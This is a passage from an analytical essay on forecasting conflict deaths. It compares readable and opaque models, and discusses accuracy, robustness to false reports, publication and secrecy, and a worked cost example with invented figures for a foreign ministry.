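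These large gaps are hard to interpret. Two of the competitors are fairly readable, but beating them is weak evidence about readable models in general. DynENet, a linear model, failed to train for many countries and produced some errors with more than fifty digits. Prophet assumes a seasonal pattern, which conflict deaths generally lack. VIEWS currently forecasts only state-based violence, while the test also counted deaths from criminal and one-sided violence. This mismatch accounts for some of the difference, but probably not much. Even if VIEWS had predicted no deaths in Mexico, which averaged about 840 a month, that would explain only about 5 per cent of its squared error one month ahead. The paper's score tables also give a single figure for each model and month, with no range across repeated training runs.

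DynAttn's lead over VIEWS on grid squares disappeared in forecasts six to eight months ahead. In the sixth and seventh months, January and February 2025, DynAttn's errors were 27.0 and 50.1 deaths per square, and those of VIEWS were almost the same. With 13,110 squares, a model would make errors of that size if it missed about 3,100 deaths in one square in January and 5,700 in the same square in February, and got every other square right. One square on the border between Congo and Rwanda had 8,814 deaths over the year, almost exactly the sum of those two numbers. Both systems apparently missed the same sudden escalation, which was the most important thing to warn about.

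The insight comes mainly from the gates that scale DynAttn's features. In the Sahel, drought and rainfall had gates as large as those for recent violence, and the paper calls climate stress a "primary driver" of deaths there. But the network after the gates has nearly 900,000 parameters and can multiply a feature with a small gate by a large weight, so a gate's size is an unreliable guide to the feature's influence unless the gate is zero.

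| Complex model | Compared with | Result | Larger than the variation between runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning models in four papers, after correction | Logistic regression | No lead in three papers; 0.01 AUC in the fourth | Too small to matter either way |
| Random forest with national conditions | Random forest on past deaths alone | Error of 0.571 against 0.572 | Not statistically significant |
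| HydraNet | VIEWS (2020) | Average precision of 0.304 against 0.272 | Probably, but no figure |
| DynAttn | VIEWS | Error of 105 deaths against 282, one month ahead | Unknown |

Only the first comparison is against a readable model. In the lower two rows, an opaque system beats VIEWS, which is also opaque because it combines many models. The large gains over VIEWS therefore do not show how much accuracy a ministry would lose by choosing a readable model. ShapeFinder, which is partly readable, had a lower error than VIEWS in most of the squares compared, though the difference was usually small.

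Making a model easier to read can still reduce its accuracy. *OptScientist* (2026) found that explicit formulas predicted better than neural networks and tree-based models on economic policy data. But restricting the formula to a simpler structure, which cut its complexity score from 131 to 79, made it less accurate on most measures. People might struggle to follow even the simpler version.

### What a better score is worth

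A more accurate forecast helps only if someone would act differently because of it. DynAttn's lead over VIEWS in country-level forecasts could come largely from one war. An error of about 3,900 deaths in one country and none elsewhere would produce VIEWS's score of 282, and Ukraine had nearly 4,800 deaths a month during the test. A better estimate of that toll may help an aid agency order supplies, but foreign ministries already know that Ukraine is dangerous.

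*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* found that in both Colombia and Indonesia, the two countries with the richest local data, models with hundreds of risk factors reliably identified where violence persists but did poorly at predicting new outbreaks and escalations. Even in the best cases, the models fell short of a workable warning system.

Forecasts based on news are more promising. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh extracted topics from 3.8 million newspaper articles and found that a random forest could use them to forecast outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful countries. This is the best argument for a complex model, because an official who would otherwise have had no warning might act on the forecast.

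Relying on tests alone is hardest to justify for these outbreaks of war. If a system detects nine of 11 onsets, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 95 per cent. To measure a rate of about 80 per cent to within five points, evaluators would need roughly 250 onsets, and they can't enlarge their sample the way a drug company can by recruiting more patients. The next war may also differ from the ones in the test far more than the next patient differs from those in a drug trial.

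Interpretable models can mislead the people who read them. Chadefaux and Schincariol warn that variables such as democracy and income imply causal claims, and that an official who sees them in a model may feel more in control than the evidence justifies. Because an interpretable model can be convincing even when it is wrong, it needs the same tests as an opaque one. Analysts who read it can also catch some faults that the tests miss.

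### When the evidence is text

Rudin's claim that simple models often do as well as complex ones applies to tables of meaningful features, not to raw text. A formula short enough to fit on a page cannot process the text of a ceasefire agreement. For a question such as whether that ceasefire will hold until March, the practical alternatives to a language model are a human forecaster or no forecast.

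That strengthens the case for an opaque model, but only for part of the work. A ministry could have a language model read the news and fill in a short form recording whether soldiers have left their posts, whether the opposition has rejected the election date, and whether a commander has threatened to resume fighting. The model would give the passage that supports each answer, and a logistic regression would turn the answers into a probability. An analyst could then check each answer against its source and see exactly how much it raised the estimated risk, which isn't possible when the language model produces the forecast directly.

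The form would lose information. If a general's statement is alarming because of what it leaves out, the form may have no question that captures the omission. The ministry could measure the loss by having both versions forecast the same live questions and comparing their Brier scores.

Language models are also easier to test than models of war onset, because language models can answer thousands of questions that settle within weeks. Good scores on those questions would justify relying on the model for similar ones, but not for predicting the start of a war, since even thousands of questions on topics such as protests and prices may include hardly any about wars that broke out.

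### Steadier but slower

Making a system robust can also cost accuracy. A common way to protect a forecast from bad data is to blend each new figure with earlier ones:

new estimate = 0.3 × this month's deaths + 0.7 × last month's estimate

Suppose a country has had a steady 10 deaths a month, and this month the reported total is 50. The system's weighted estimate rises to 22, just below an alarm set at 25. If the reports were false and next month's figure is 10 again, the estimate drops to 18 and the system has avoided a false alarm. If the fighting is real and another 50 people die, the estimate reaches 30 and the alarm comes a month late. The two cases look identical after the first month, so no choice of weights can ignore the false report and still react at once to the real one. The system needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a second independent source.

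The delay may not show in the average score. Quiet months far outnumber outbreaks, so a slower model can gain more from ignoring noise than it loses by missing the first weeks of a war. A ministry buying a robust system should ask how many weeks after an outbreak its forecast rises. HydraNet has a milder form of the problem. Von der Maase froze the network's long-term memory during forecasting to stop its forecasts from running out of control, and believes this is partly why the forecasts change too little.

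Some protections against planted news have had larger drawbacks than others. One of Zhang and Stadie's filters threw away a third of the genuine passages, while Lu and Zhang limited their system to the 2,000 most common publishers without losing accuracy. Averaging many models steadies a forecast but makes it harder to interpret.

The main drawback of traceability is the time it takes, which depends on whether software or people do the work. Software can save the data, settings and pages used in a forecast as it runs, so logging need not delay a warning, but human review does. A day's review hardly matters for a three-year forecast, but it could make a warning of an attack tonight useless. In an emergency, an agency could send the warning immediately, mark it as unreviewed, and limit what anyone may do in response. For example, an unreviewed warning might justify phoning an embassy but not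 boarding a ship.

### What to publish

Kapoor and Narayanan found the four errors in the civil war studies because the researchers had shared their code and data. Nobody could have found them by reading the papers alone. A system that an agency keeps secret may contain the same errors, and the agency may never learn of them.

Adversaries can also read published code, and an interpretable model is especially useful to them. A neighbouring government that knew the weights in the earlier logistic regression could work out which false reports would raise the forecast from 4 to 20 per cent. Interpretability therefore conflicts with security here, even if the model is perfectly accurate.

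Secrecy protects less than it seems to, however. The attacker in Zhang and Stadie's experiments knew only the question and still reversed most of the forecasts, so hiding the code would not have helped. Hiding the code would make it harder for an adversary to find the smallest change that sets off an alarm, but for that purpose it is more useful to hide the exact thresholds and the current list of sources than the general method.

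Chadefaux and Schincariol argue that models based on past deaths are harder to manipulate than those based on income or political ratings, because governments can influence such ratings but would struggle to hide deaths from several sources at once. They concede that anyone who expects violence to trigger an intervention may suppress reports or stage events.

They also warn against tuning policy too closely to a forecast. Rebels may move away from a district that the forecast marks as dangerous, or a government may attack first. *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls this effect "performativity" and notes that it often appears in machine learning as distribution shift. Publishing a forecast can therefore make it less accurate, but keeping it secret would leave the people in danger without a warning.

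Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" that could help with secret systems. In it, researchers must argue that the training and test data were separate, that each feature was legitimate to use, and that the test cases represent the cases of interest. An agency could publish such a sheet without revealing its sources. But as they point out, nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, so the agency would still need outside inspectors with security clearance to run the system. It could then publish old forecasts and their scores once these no longer help an adversary.

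### One choice, with costs

In a working paper also called *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller (2021) proposes building forecasts into models of the decisions they inform. A simple model of this kind shows when readability is worth more than accuracy.

Take the earlier 10,000 country-months with 100 outbreaks, and suppose that a missed outbreak costs a ministry £50 million and a false warning £1 million. The opaque model is slightly better on both kinds of mistake. Analysts then review every warning and cancel those they believe are false. With the readable model they can see that a warning rests on, say, a mistaken report of a coup, so they catch half of the false ones. With the opaque model they catch one in nine. In both cases they also cancel one warning that was right. All the figures are invented:

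| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed outbreaks | 20 | 22 |
| False warnings | 495 | 520 |
| Cost before review | £1,495 million | £1,620 million |
| False warnings left after review | 440 | 260 |
| Missed outbreaks after review | 21 | 23 |
| Cost after review | £1,490 million | £1,410 million |

The review turns the opaque model's £125 million cost advantage into an £80 million advantage for the readable model. The readable model becomes cheaper once analysts catch more than 180 of its 520 false warnings, or about 35 per cent.

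The result depends heavily on how often analysts cancel a correct warning. If seeing the model's reasons made them overconfident and they wrongly cancelled three instead of one, the readable model would cost £1,510 million and lose again. The relative cost of the two mistakes matters as well. With one wrong cancellation each, the readable model wins only if a missed outbreak costs less than 90 times as much as a false warning. A ministry deciding whether to evacuate an embassy is probably below that ratio, because evacuations are expensive. One deciding whether to read a file or phone an ambassador may be far above it, and should prefer the opaque model if its lead is real. (Two outbreaks in a hundred could easily be chance.)

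The experiments on analysts do not provide these catch rates for conflict forecasts. Before buying, a ministry would have to plant errors in both systems' inputs and measure how many its own staff catch.

A ministry may not have to choose only one model. *AALF* (2024), which studied forecasting problems other than conflict, found that using a simple linear model for most forecasts and a complex model for the other 10 to 15 per cent could come close to the complex model's accuracy. That result assumed a perfect rule for when to switch, which no ministry has. A rougher rule would be to issue the readable model's forecast by default and send a case to an analyst whenever the opaque model gives a very different figure. This would also help analysts find outbreaks of conflict that the readable model misses, which they could never find by reviewing only its warnings.
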